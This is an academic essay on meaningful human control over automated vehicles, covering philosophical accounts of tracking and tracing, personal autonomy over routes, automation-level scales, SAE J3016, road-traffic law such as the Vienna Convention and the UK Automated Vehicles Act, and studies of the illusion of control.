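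Tracing requires the same person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how these can be split between a car's manufacturer and its driver. The manufacturer knows the limits of its system, and perhaps also how badly people supervise machines, but it passes the responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions and does not regard preventing the danger as its job. The driver knows that she is responsible but does not recognize the danger, because she overestimates the car or her own ability to take over.

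What people know about a device can affect how well they use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high still tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Similarly, a passenger who knows that the slow stop button has a five-second delay can press it early to stop for a fallen tree, while one who expects the car to stop at once may wait too long.

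On this account, a person can have meaningful control from far away and long in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that somebody must always make a decision close to the moment of action. They also count changes to the surroundings, so a car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues write that people and institutions should remain "ultimately", though not necessarily directly, in control of driving.

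This may be only accountability rather than control, since an engineer who wrote braking software three years ago cannot stop a car today. Santoni de Sio and colleagues partly concede this by calling their theory a control philosophy and not an operational theory of control. Meeting the theory's two conditions also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, which is why he is to blame. So if a manufacturer truthfully states that its car is under meaningful human control, a passenger learns that someone is answerable for a crash, but not whether she can stop the car.

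### Near and distant reasons

Tracking does not specify whose reasons a car should respond to, or which of them. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and go home because she needs to sleep before work. All of these reasons explain the same turn of the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the car does. The nearest are intentions such as braking now or steering right. Plans such as getting home safely are further away, and a society's laws and values are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car through nearer ones.

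The scale resembles Michon's levels, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio map his operational tasks onto near intentions and his strategic tasks onto plans. They depart from his model because they find it too undemanding for automated cars. Under his model, a person holding "very loose reins" would count as in control if she chose a destination and the car pursued it by processes she did not understand. The model also applies to both people and software, although only people can bear responsibility. Finally, it concerns one driver and her vehicle, whereas the scale can include designers, lawmakers and other road users, whose reasons the car may also have to follow.

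Time matters on the scale only for the order of the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late. The intention to steer round a crater is still the nearest reason, however long the delay. They are right about the order, but control depends on more than the order, because the vehicle may drive into the crater within those 14 minutes. A test of tracking therefore needs a deadline, as Dennett's definition did in the case of the child.

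Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to explain what was missing in a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded to the driver's near intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive alive. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it also failed to detect that he was in no position to step in, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. They conclude that better automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, which supports Di Nucci's view that people can gain control by delegating.

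One of their two fictional cases shows a car that follows its owner's plan against her present intention. Lucy owns an expensive car with an autopilot, but she distrusts it and drives home by hand on a foggy night. A wrecked car is lying in her lane, and she cannot see it. Her car follows two rules:

1. Act on a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, act on the nearest.

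Lucy's wish to drive by hand passes the first rule, so the car lets her steer. Near the wreck, her nearest reason is to keep going straight, but that would defeat her more distant reason, which is to get home safely. The car therefore stops following her steering, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck. Once past it, she wants to slow down and pull over, which conflicts with nothing, so the car follows her commands again. She had no operational control for a few seconds, but the car was carrying out her plan.

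The example assumes that the car has detected the wreck correctly. If its sensors had mistaken fog for an obstacle, it would have overridden Lucy needlessly and perhaps steered her into a ditch. The rules rank Lucy's plan above her steering, but in practice they also rank the car's assessment of what the plan requires above hers.

In the other case, John comes to the same spot with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and wants to go home. The car starts to pull over, and when he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, it disconnects both. Then it stops, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest. By the same two rules, a legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home, so it overrides the plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like this, and that reasonable people may disagree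 about which reasons a car should follow.

Lucy had not seen the wreck and would have swerved by herself if she had, so the car made up for what she didn't know. It overrode John's will, because he had seen everything he needed to see and still wanted to drive on. The rules class both cases as a conflict between a nearer and a more distant reason, without distinguishing correcting a driver's ignorance from overriding a driver's will.

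### Two meanings of "reason"

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" can mean two things. A person's motivating reasons are the considerations that move her, while her normative reasons are those that count in favour of an action, whether or not they move her. John's motivating reasons all favoured driving home, but he also had a normative reason to stop, since someone might have been hurt.

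Whether the car tracked John's reasons therefore depends on what "reasons" means. If reasons are motives, the car tracked those of the legislators who wanted drivers to stop, not John's. If they are normative reasons, the car tracked John's better than he did. The two meanings also lead to different answers in the case of the unlawful commander, whose weapon follows his motives although he has no good reason to attack civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count that case as tracking, so they seem to have motives in mind there.

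Veluwenkamp thinks most contributors to the debate have read the tracking condition as being about motives or something close to them. He argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that designing for the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. For example, a car that carried out a drunk driver's wish to race through a village would follow the driver's motives, but it would hardly provide the kind of control people hoped to preserve.

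Tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible by showing whose reasons the system followed. However, on some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism (the view that the right act is the one with the best results), normative reasons are the same for everyone. If an injured person's need gives everyone the same reason to help, a car that stops to help tracks John's reasons, the legislators' and those of a stranger in another country, so tracking doesn't single out anyone. Veluwenkamp concludes that the framework must assume that normative reasons differ from person to person, which conflicts with those theories.

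Defenders could accept this. A manufacturer's role alone plausibly gives it a reason to test its brakes that a passenger does not have. Defenders could also rely on tracing to single someone out, since tracing requires a person with the right understanding, regardless of whose reasons the car followed. But then tracking would contribute less to assigning responsibility than its proponents claimed.

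Some of their own remarks suggest a mixed view. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral decision. Santoni de Sio and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a system should follow its controllers' intentions and goals, considered for their moral relevance. On this view, tracking starts from what people want and then filters it by moral relevance. This would exclude the drunk driver's wish to race, but it does not settle John's case. A tired man's wish to go home is morally relevant too, and the filter does not determine how much it should weigh against a stranger's injuries.

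More recent work has not removed the ambiguity. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises the divergence in interpretations of the idea and offers principles for applying it to any autonomous system. He reports that researchers on automated driving can now score how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and that they have added the vehicle and its surroundings to the scale of reasons. Yet he summarises tracking as requiring a system to adhere to human reasons and intentions, as if the two never differed.

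*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises a further problem for both tracking and tracing, which arises when reasons do not settle what to do. Suppose one route is shorter and the other spares the residents of a quiet street, and there is no common measure for comparing these benefits. A good reason supports either route, so it is hard to test whether the car tracked the balance of reasons, and hard for anyone to explain why it took one route rather than the other.

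The right meaning of "reason" may depend on the purpose. For preventing harm and assigning blame, it makes sense that a car should do what people have good reason to do. But if a car always did what its passenger had good reason to do, regardless of what she wanted, she would be well looked after but have very little say over her own journey. Personal autonomy requires the car's behavior to give weight to some of her wishes just because they are hers.

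### Which decisions belong to the user

An expert group advising the European Commission named personal autonomy as one of eight ethical principles for automated vehicles in 2020. It said cars should protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to set their own standards and ends in pursuit of a good life. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, argues that these two demands favour different cars. Autonomy in the sense of making one's own driving decisions favours partly automated cars, in which a person shares the driving. Fully automated cars do more for people's freedom to live as they like, since a blind woman could travel alone, and someone with a long commute could read on the way or choose a home further from work.

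Fossa considers whether a fully automated car could satisfy both demands by letting its users set preferences in advance. He doubts that such indirect control would be enough. But a car that drives itself can also take requests during the trip, as Terken and Pfleging propose. A blind passenger can ask for another road or a longer gap to the lorry in front. This would narrow the conflict, though it would remain for people who value doing the driving themselves and for emergencies in which a request comes too late.

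Fossa also worries that driving automation, at any level, may let designers, manufacturers and policy-makers make personal decisions that they have neither the right nor any special competence to make. Even a car with little automation could have a speed control that the driver cannot override in an emergency. For more highly automated cars, his examples include how much distance the car leaves to cyclists, how it behaves at pedestrian crossings, and whether it takes a route past cameras that a user would have avoided to protect her privacy. He also mentions the much-discussed question of who should decide how a car distributes harm in an unavoidable collision.

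These examples do not seem equally strong. How much room a car leaves a cyclist matters more to the cyclist than to the driver, so the driver's right to decide is weak. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have automated cars follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but probably not an individual driver's interpretation of them. That seems the better view where other people's safety is concerned. A user could still ask for more room than the rules require, since this puts no cyclist at risk. Fossa's complaint is much more convincing when applied to avoiding the cameras, which mainly affects the user.

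Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, recommends going through a car's functions one at a time and asking whether each must stay under the user's control for her autonomy to be respected. He does not list the decisions that belong to the user, but he works through automated route planning as an example, partly using three conditions of autonomy from the philosopher John Danaher: the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

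Route planning often helps with the first two conditions. A car with live traffic data can find the quickest route better than most people can, and it can take someone who doesn't know a city to its hospital. The main danger is manipulation. A car could take its passengers past shops that had paid for the detour. An ordinary navigation system could suggest the same detour, but the driver would still have to turn the wheel. An automated car drives the route it has computed, and the passenger may never learn that there was another one.

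Fossa suggests letting users choose the criteria for their routes, and asking for their consent to this kind of advertising. He also explains that criteria chosen in advance will not always suit the situation. For example, a woman may tell her car to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but not mean this to apply on an emergency trip to the hospital. People often discover what they want only when the situation arises, and a driver can then act on it even if it differs from what they wanted before. This is an argument for letting users change the route during the journey. There is usually time to do so, so a spoken request or a map on a screen would be enough.

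There are also reasons for overruling the user. A public authority could reduce congestion and energy use by distributing cars across the road network, but this would work less well if every passenger insisted on her preferred route. Fossa accepts that autonomy may sometimes have to give way to such aims, but adds that central control would bring risks of surveillance and cyberattack. He does not say how large the benefit must be to justify overruling the user.

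His objection to designers suggests a partial answer. A manufacturer that sells detours to shops has no right to decide for its passengers and gains from doing so. A legislature that closes a road to through traffic is addressing a problem that drivers cause one another, and the people it restricts can vote it out. The state therefore has a better claim than the manufacturer over shared resources such as road space, but this gives it no claim over where people go. An authority that sends a passenger round by the ring road delays her by some minutes, whereas one that refuses to take her to a political meeting prevents her from doing what she wanted the car for.

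### Whether control is good in itself

A person may lose something by not controlling a car, even if she gets everything she wants from it. Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, observes that writers who warn about losing control over advanced AI tend to assume that more control is always better, but that some control, such as control over other people, is ethically problematic. Other forms are good, perhaps in themselves and not only for what they secure. Self-control is the most natural example.

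Nyholm is mainly concerned with humanoid robots, because controlling something so like a person might be objectionable in the way that controlling a person is. Controlling a car doesn't raise that worry, but whoever controls a car also controls the people inside it. This control can be wrong, as when a driver refuses to stop and let a passenger out. It isn't always wrong, since a bus driver also decides where passengers go and does them no wrong. The difference seems to depend on whether the passengers agreed to it and whether they can get out.

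For a passenger, directing a car may be close to having control over herself, because the car carries her body. Suppose two cars would take her home by the same pleasant road. One asks her which way she wants to go, and the other always predicts her answer correctly without asking. If control were valuable only for what it secures, she would have no reason to prefer the car that asks. Many people would probably still prefer it, which is some evidence that control over the route is valuable in itself.

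The evidence is weak, because it is hard to imagine a perfect predictor without suspecting that it will be wrong one day. Someone who prefers the car that asks may be insuring herself against that day, in which case she values control as a safeguard rather than for its own sake. The same thought experiment gives a different result for emergency braking. If a machine braked correctly every time, few passengers would mind not having pressed the pedal themselves. Those who would mind are mostly people who enjoy driving, and they would miss the activity more than the power to stop.

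### Brakes, routes and rides

In the case of the child in the road, responsibility requires that a competent person made sure the car would brake and accepts that they must answer for it if it does not. That person need not be in the car. Giving the passenger a brake pedal could even make matters worse, because a passenger who is reading will probably not press it in time, but the manufacturer can now say that she could have. She would become the person to blame without gaining the ability to prevent the harm, which is the kind of gap that tracing is meant to expose.

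Autonomy does not give her much of a claim to the emergency brake either, since stopping for a child is not a matter of personal taste. But it does give her a strong claim to be able to stop the vehicle and get out if she feels sick, is frightened of another passenger or has changed her mind about the trip. The slow stop button would satisfy this claim.

With the shortcut, by contrast, personal autonomy matters more than responsibility. Her choice between two lawful roads seldom affects anyone else's safety, so responsibility hardly requires that she make it. But the choice matters to her, because she may want to see the river or avoid the street where she had an accident. A car that refuses all such requests could be under a high degree of meaningful human control, with engineers who understand it and answer for it, and still give her no say in her route.

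The roller coaster can also be under meaningful human control, even though the rider does not control it. Its designers made it safe largely by shaping its surroundings, such as by fencing off the track so that no child can step in front of the train. Planners might similarly give an automated car its own lane. If a wheel fails, responsibility can be traced to an engineer, an inspector or an operator. The rider can also be responsible for harm if he ignores the instruction to empty his pockets and his phone falls and hits someone below. He could not control the phone as it fell, but he could have emptied his pockets in the queue and, like the drunk driver, he knew the risk.

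The rider can also be fully autonomous while the bar holds him down. He knew what the ride would be like, he could have walked away, and he wanted to be powerless for two minutes. His autonomy depends on those facts, not on having controls in his seat. If he wanted only one lap and the operator sends the train round again without asking, he has as much control over the train as before but less autonomy, because the operator has decided for him.

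Passengers who give up driving can be autonomous in the same way. But a journey usually lasts longer than a ride, and their reasons for making it can change on the way. A woman who chooses her destination and then goes to sleep in an automated car is living as she decided to. If her daughter's school rings halfway there, she will need a way to turn the car round.

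## How engineering standards and the law use the word

Whether that woman can turn the car round depends on what its engineers built into it, and partly on what the law made them build. Engineers and lawyers both call this kind of power "control", but they use the word for different purposes, so the same person in the same seat can have control under one standard or law but not under another.

### Ten levels of automation

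Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of human and computer control, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person decides and does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs her afterwards, at level 8 it informs her only if she asks, at level 9 it does so only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it ignores her.

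Suppose an automated car finds the passenger's shortcut by itself. At level 5 it asks her and takes the turn if she agrees. At level 6 it announces the turn and takes it unless she objects within, say, ten seconds. At level 7 it takes the turn and then tells her.

On this scale, more automation generally means less human control, but levels 7, 8 and 9 give the driver equally little say over a turn and differ only in what she learns about it. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car could then be rated as highly automated in detecting hazards but less so in braking for them.

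Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that even the refined scheme treats full automation as the goal and leads designers to think that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control, so that a device can be high or low on each. Airbags and anti-lock brakes are high in automation and low in human control, because they have to act before a person could. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano are the reverse, and people like them that way. A mousetrap is low on both. Lifts, phone cameras and well-designed thermostats are, in his view, high on both. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated but lacking in human control, and would like cars to be high on both by 2040.

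### Does the second axis hide a question?

Shneiderman's examples show that a highly automated device can leave its user with a great deal of control, but they are less clear about what the user controls. Someone in a lift chooses the floor but cannot choose the speed or open the doors between floors. A single score for "human control" has to average her control over all three.

His example of a hospital pain pump has the same feature. The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose, but the pump gives no further doses during a lockout period, typically six to ten minutes, and limits the total over one to four hours. The patient controls the timing, within limits, and the hospital controls the maximum. Neither has to give up control for the other to have it, because they control different things. For the maximum dose alone, the old trade-off still applies, since any power the patient gained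 to exceed it would be power the hospital lost.

The phone camera, by contrast, sets the focus automatically, but if it picks a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct it. Both the machine and the user control the focus, but the machine exercises its control while the user's is on standby. Cruise control is similar, because the driver can brake at any moment. So high automation and high human control over the same thing are compatible, provided that the person has time to step in, which she does not with an airbag.

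The axis also doesn't show who has the control. Shneiderman expects cars to gradually need less control by drivers and get more supervision from regional centres, which would manage thousands of cars much as air traffic controllers manage planes. People would have plenty of control over such a system, but the passenger with a shortcut in mind might have none. Her car could still sit at the same point on the chart as one that takes her requests.

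Shneiderman writes that researchers still need objective measures of control for different tasks. Until they have them, his framework is more useful for arguing against a false assumption than for comparing two cars.

### Why SAE discourages the word

Shneiderman counts the SAE levels of driving automation as another one-dimensional scale. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels, "strongly discourage[s]" describing a driver or a system as having control, in a section on terms to avoid, for two main reasons. The word has so many technical, legal and popular meanings that it can confuse readers unless the writer qualifies it carefully. Saying that the driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle.

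They prefer to specify who performs the "dynamic driving task", which they break down into six subtasks:

1. steering
2. accelerating and slowing down
3. monitoring the road and recognising what is on it
4. responding to what is there
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable, for example by signalling or sounding the horn

The definition of the dynamic driving task excludes strategic functions such as "selection of destinations and waypoints". A shortcut is a choice of waypoints, so the passenger who asks for one is not asking to do any of the driving task. A Level 5 system can perform the whole task and still go wherever she tells it. Shneiderman's complaint about the levels is therefore right about the driving task, which the levels do divide between person and machine, but not about the choice of route.

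Although choosing the route is not part of the driving task, the choice does not necessarily belong to the passenger. SAE International lists authorising each trip, including selecting its route, among the functions of whoever runs a fleet of driverless vehicles. A robotaxi company could therefore choose the route and still comply with the standard. It could also provide no brake pedal for passengers, because a Level 4 or 5 system need not let a user take over the driving when something fails. The system's designers may prevent users from taking over to reduce the risk of a crash.

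SAE J3016 does not avoid the word "control" entirely. It defines "lateral vehicle motion control" for steering and "longitudinal vehicle motion control" for changes of speed. Both terms state what is being controlled, which the sentence "the driver has control" does not.

SAE published a new edition in September 2026 with simpler descriptions of the six levels, none of which contains the word "control".

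### Engineers, lawyers and false friends

The 2021 edition takes its advice on the word from Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who also trained as an engineer. In "Engineers and Lawyers Should Speak the Same Robot Language" (2015), Smith argues that the two professions use many of the same terms with different meanings. He compares these terms to false friends, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. The differences are harder to notice when both sides are speaking English.

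Engineers usually use "control" to mean a feedback loop. A cruise control system, for example, measures the car's speed many times a second, compares it with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the engine to reduce the difference. An engineer can therefore say that the system controls the speed, while a lawyer can say that the driver is in control of the car, meaning that she has the authority to change the speed and is responsible for it. If the car hits someone and a witness accurately says that "the system was in control" in the engineering sense, a jury may think the witness is saying who was to blame.

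Smith asks anyone who uses the word to first describe the control system they have in mind, rather than asking one profession to adopt the other's definition. The description should give the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer has fixed them, and say what authority people or computers have over the rest. For the passenger with the stop button, the input is her press, the output is a halt at the roadside, and the car has authority over where it halts. This description would correct the impression that she can stop for a child, and would do so more reliably if Smith had also included the time the process takes.

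### The driver's duty

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Under Article 13, the driver must be able to perform all the manoeuvres required of her, and must choose a speed at which she can stop within the distance she can see ahead and short of any foreseeable obstruction.

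This meaning of control is more exact than most, because it requires a driver to be able to stop within the distance she can see. The alert driver in the earlier example needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If fog cuts her view to 20 metres, she must slow to about 40 km/h. If she stays at 50 km/h, her steering and brakes still work, but she does not have the control that Article 13 requires.

The requirement to be "able to control" does not make clear whether standby control is enough. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but it has joined the Geneva Convention of 1949, which has nearly the same wording. Smith argued in 2012 that an automated car would probably satisfy this wording if a human could intervene. Similarly, a 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention accepts driver assistance systems that meet international vehicle regulations, and accepts others if the driver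 can override them or switch them off.

Neither solution helps with a car with nobody in the driving seat. The countries in the convention therefore added Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022. Under the article, a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones and domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose domestic rules the system meets, so the same car may need a driver elsewhere.

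The amendment defines an automated driving system as one that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control covers the real-time operational and tactical functions of moving the vehicle, which is almost exactly what SAE calls the dynamic driving task. The diplomats used the word "control", which the engineers had rejected for the same thing. They avoided the ambiguity by defining the term, but someone who reads "dynamic control" in a newspaper will not have the definition.

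Article 34bis only removes the objection that the vehicle has no driver, and does not make the computer a driver who owes duties. National law mostly determines who has the duty to be able to stop within the visible distance.

### In a position to control, but not controlling

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge". This is a person who is in an authorised automated vehicle and in position to exercise control of it, but is not controlling it, while a feature designed for such a user is engaged. "Control" in the Act means control of the vehicle's motion, so a person who has only typed in a destination is not controlling the car.

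The user-in-charge is generally not guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities have to deal with the company behind the system. She keeps other duties of a driver, such as having insurance. She loses her immunity if the car asks her to take over and the time allowed runs out. Because she may have to take over, the Law Commissions, whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, wanted her to be licensed and fit to drive.

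The user-in-charge sits where she could control the car, but she may not have standby control because she may not meet Frankfurt's condition of being ready to step in. The Act does not expect her to watch the road or assume that she could save the child in front of the car. A car counts as travelling "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Her legal responsibility matches what she can do. She is not to blame for a collision that she could not have prevented while reading, but she becomes answerable after a warning that gives her time to act.

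For vehicles that need no such person, the Act provides for licensed operators to oversee the journey. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Drunk and asleep in a parked car

American drink-driving law uses the word much more broadly. Many states punish people for being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk, even if they have not driven it. This lets police stop someone who is about to drive away.

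In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction of a man whom police had found drunk and asleep in the driver's seat of a car parked on the shoulder of a road, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The court did not think legislators had meant to punish people for using a parked car as shelter. It told judges to consider six factors, none of which is decisive alone: whether the engine is running, where the person is sitting, whether he is awake, where the key is, whether the headlights are on, and whether the car is in the road or legally parked.

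The Minnesota Supreme Court was stricter in *State v. Fleck* (2010). It upheld the conviction of a man who was asleep in the driver's seat of his own car, parked in his space at home, with the keys in the centre console. The car would not start when officers later tried it. Minnesota's statute no longer contains the word "actual", and the court's test was roughly whether the person had the means to set the car moving and was close to its controls.

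For Dennett or Frankfurt, a man asleep in a car that will not start controls nothing. The legal meaning makes sense only in view of its purpose. It covers power that a person might use later, because that person is unfit to use it. SAE International's levels also apply whether or not the user is awake, but only because they describe assigned roles. A Level 3 user who improperly falls asleep is still the person meant to take over.

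The drink-driving test could lead to an absurd result in a robotaxi. A drunk passenger who taps "start" on a screen has the means to set the car moving and is close to its only controls. Convicting her would discourage drunk people from letting someone else drive them home, which is what legislators want them to do. The Minnesota court's list of relevant circumstances includes whether the person was a passenger, so a judge could rely on that to find that she was not in control. Florida avoids the question by treating the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged. A car with a steering wheel is a harder case, because a drunk owner could grab the wheel and endanger people.

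### Control through design

Some regulators use "human control" to describe what happens before anyone gets into the vehicle. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) examined US policy documents on automated weapons and cars, mainly from 2012 to 2018, and divided human control into direct and indirect control.

Direct control is the power to act on the system while it runs. A human "in the loop" acts on it constantly, like an ordinary driver, while a human "on the loop" can override it as a last resort. Remote control can take either form. Indirect control comes from the design. It includes testing a system until people can rely on it to behave predictably, and choosing the ethical principles it will follow in an unavoidable crash.

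In the period Firlej and Taeihagh studied, the states had taken four approaches. Some, such as New Jersey, had no rule on whether an automated car needed a human driver. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over, but did not specify the driver's tasks. California allowed empty cars if a remote operator could monitor them and take over. Florida no longer required a human driver in the vehicle. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that state legislators cared mainly about safety and saw the human driver as a temporary backup.

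A military example shows how limited direct control can be. A weapon picks its own target, and a person can veto the attack but has very little time to do it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but whether the person controls the weapon depends on how long the veto period is, which the scale does not specify. The US Department of Defense avoided the word "control" in its 2012 directive, which instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials considered "control" misleading because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. They also raised the problem of the operator who approves every recommendation by reflex.

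The typology is useful for sorting rules, since a rule about testing and a rule about brake pedals need different inspectors. It is less convincing where it counts reliability as a form of human control. Firlej and Taeihagh describe indirect control as a level of trust that people can have in a system's performance. But as the earlier comparison of delegation and trust showed, trusting a car's brakes is not controlling them, and here the engineers who test and adjust the braking have that control.

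### A passenger's request to stop

In European Union law, Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, including those without a driver's seat. It requires the vehicle to give its occupants a means of requesting a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a stop, and a way to get out once it has stopped. The word "request" is precise, because the system carries out the manoeuvre.

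During such a manoeuvre the vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except in a severe failure, and stop in the safest place possible. At 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 24 metres. If a child is 30 metres ahead, the formula for the longest useful delay gives 0.4 seconds for the passenger to notice and press the button and for the car to respond, which hardly anyone could manage, even if the car stops in its lane without looking for a better place. The regulation covers this case through requirements for how the automated system itself detects and avoids collisions.

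The request to stop is therefore useful mainly to a passenger who wants to get out, and the button is more like the emergency handle on a train than a brake pedal. Such a passenger can wait half a minute for the vehicle to stop, and a sudden halt in the middle of the road might be worse for her than not stopping at all.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

In the United States, the obstacle for cars without a driver's seat has been vehicle standards written for cars with human drivers. For example, a rule that a switch must be within the driver's reach doesn't clearly apply to a cabin with only passenger seats. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, adapted its rules on protecting occupants in a crash to such vehicles in 2022, but other standards written for human drivers remained. A maker whose vehicle does not meet a standard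 can apply for an exemption, which federal law has long limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per maker.

In September 2026 the Department of Transportation released a national strategy for automated vehicles. According to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the department accepts that applying the old standards unchanged to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals can create barriers that serve no safety purpose. The department promises to keep modernising the standards and to process exemptions faster and more predictably. The strategy is non-binding guidance.

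NHTSA took a first concrete step on 23 October, when it proposed changes to the federal vehicle lighting standard. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes a plan to remove unnecessary requirements for manual controls and dashboard indicator lights in vehicles with automated driving systems. The public had until 25 November to comment, and NHTSA scheduled a workshop for early December that would cover the exemption process. So in late 2026 the United States had no general ban on cars without steering wheels or pedals, but it had not finished rewriting the standards. A manufacturer still had to check its design against each standard and seek an exemption from any the design did not meet.

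China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems had won formal approval. Under the 1998 agreement on such regulations, countries that vote for a regulation agree to start their own process for adopting it. The approval alone does not change what manufacturers must fit to cars in those countries.

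While federal regulators remove controls from the cabin, California is regulating the people who may control the car remotely. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) covers Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September. From July 2028, the law will regulate where remote drivers are located and what licences they hold, and it will require technicians who can attend incidents on site. It follows complaints that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. If an empty car is blocking a hydrant, a firefighter needs someone who can move it, and a menu that lets passengers choose a route doesn't help her.

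### The texts side by side

The table shows which kind of control each text covers and who is supposed to have it. Only the drink-driving rule forbids control instead of assigning it.

| Text | Control over what | Whose | Exercised or standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International, 2021 | Steering, speed, monitoring and manoeuvres, but not destination or route | Driver, system or both, depending on the level. The standard is voluntary | Exercised, with a person on standby at Level 3 |
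| Vienna Convention, Articles 8 and 13 | Speed and manoeuvres, including stopping within the visible distance | The driver | The driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times |
| Vienna Convention, Article 34bis | "Dynamic control" of the vehicle | An automated system that meets the applicable rules | Exercised |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle's motion | The system. A user-in-charge sits in position to take over, or a licensed operator oversees the trip | Exercised by the system, possible for the user |
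| Maryland drink-driving law | Driving the car, or being placed to drive it | Nobody who is drunk | Either |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Stopping and getting out | The occupants, by request | Standby |
| US federal vehicle standards, late 2026 | Hand and foot controls, where a standard assumes a driver | The maker must fit them or obtain an exemption | Standby until somebody uses them |
| California Senate Bill 1246, from July 2028 | Driving from a distance | Remote drivers who meet the state's rules | Either |

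None of these provisions entitles a passenger to change the route, which is understandable because legislators and standards committees were mostly trying to prevent injuries. Companies may well offer the choice anyway because customers like it. If a car stopped accepting new destinations mid-trip, the passenger would still have a legal claim, at least in the EU, to a button that lets her get out.

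## Experiments on driving, riding and sharing the controls

The law can give passengers a stop button even if nobody knows how having one affects them. Psychologists and engineers study the effects of control by giving one person control of a vehicle, giving another the same journey without it, and comparing the two. The results are hard to interpret because the person at the controls also knows what the vehicle will do next, has something to do, and believes that she is in charge. Any of these could explain a difference between her and the passenger.

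### Imagining the driver's seat

In 1993 the British psychologist Frank McKenna asked people to judge how likely they were to have an accident, either while driving or while riding as a passenger. They thought an accident less likely when they imagined driving, and rated their own risk as a passenger as about average. General optimism does not explain this well, because it should lower people's estimates in both cases. McKenna concluded that the drivers had an illusion of control, meaning they overestimated their power to prevent an accident.

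In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) tested whether imagining control changes what people choose. They showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic, telling half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. They measured how fast the participants wanted to go, how closely they would follow another car, which gaps they would pull into and when they would overtake. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures. Because both groups were watching videos and had the same actual control, the instruction alone changed the speed they preferred.

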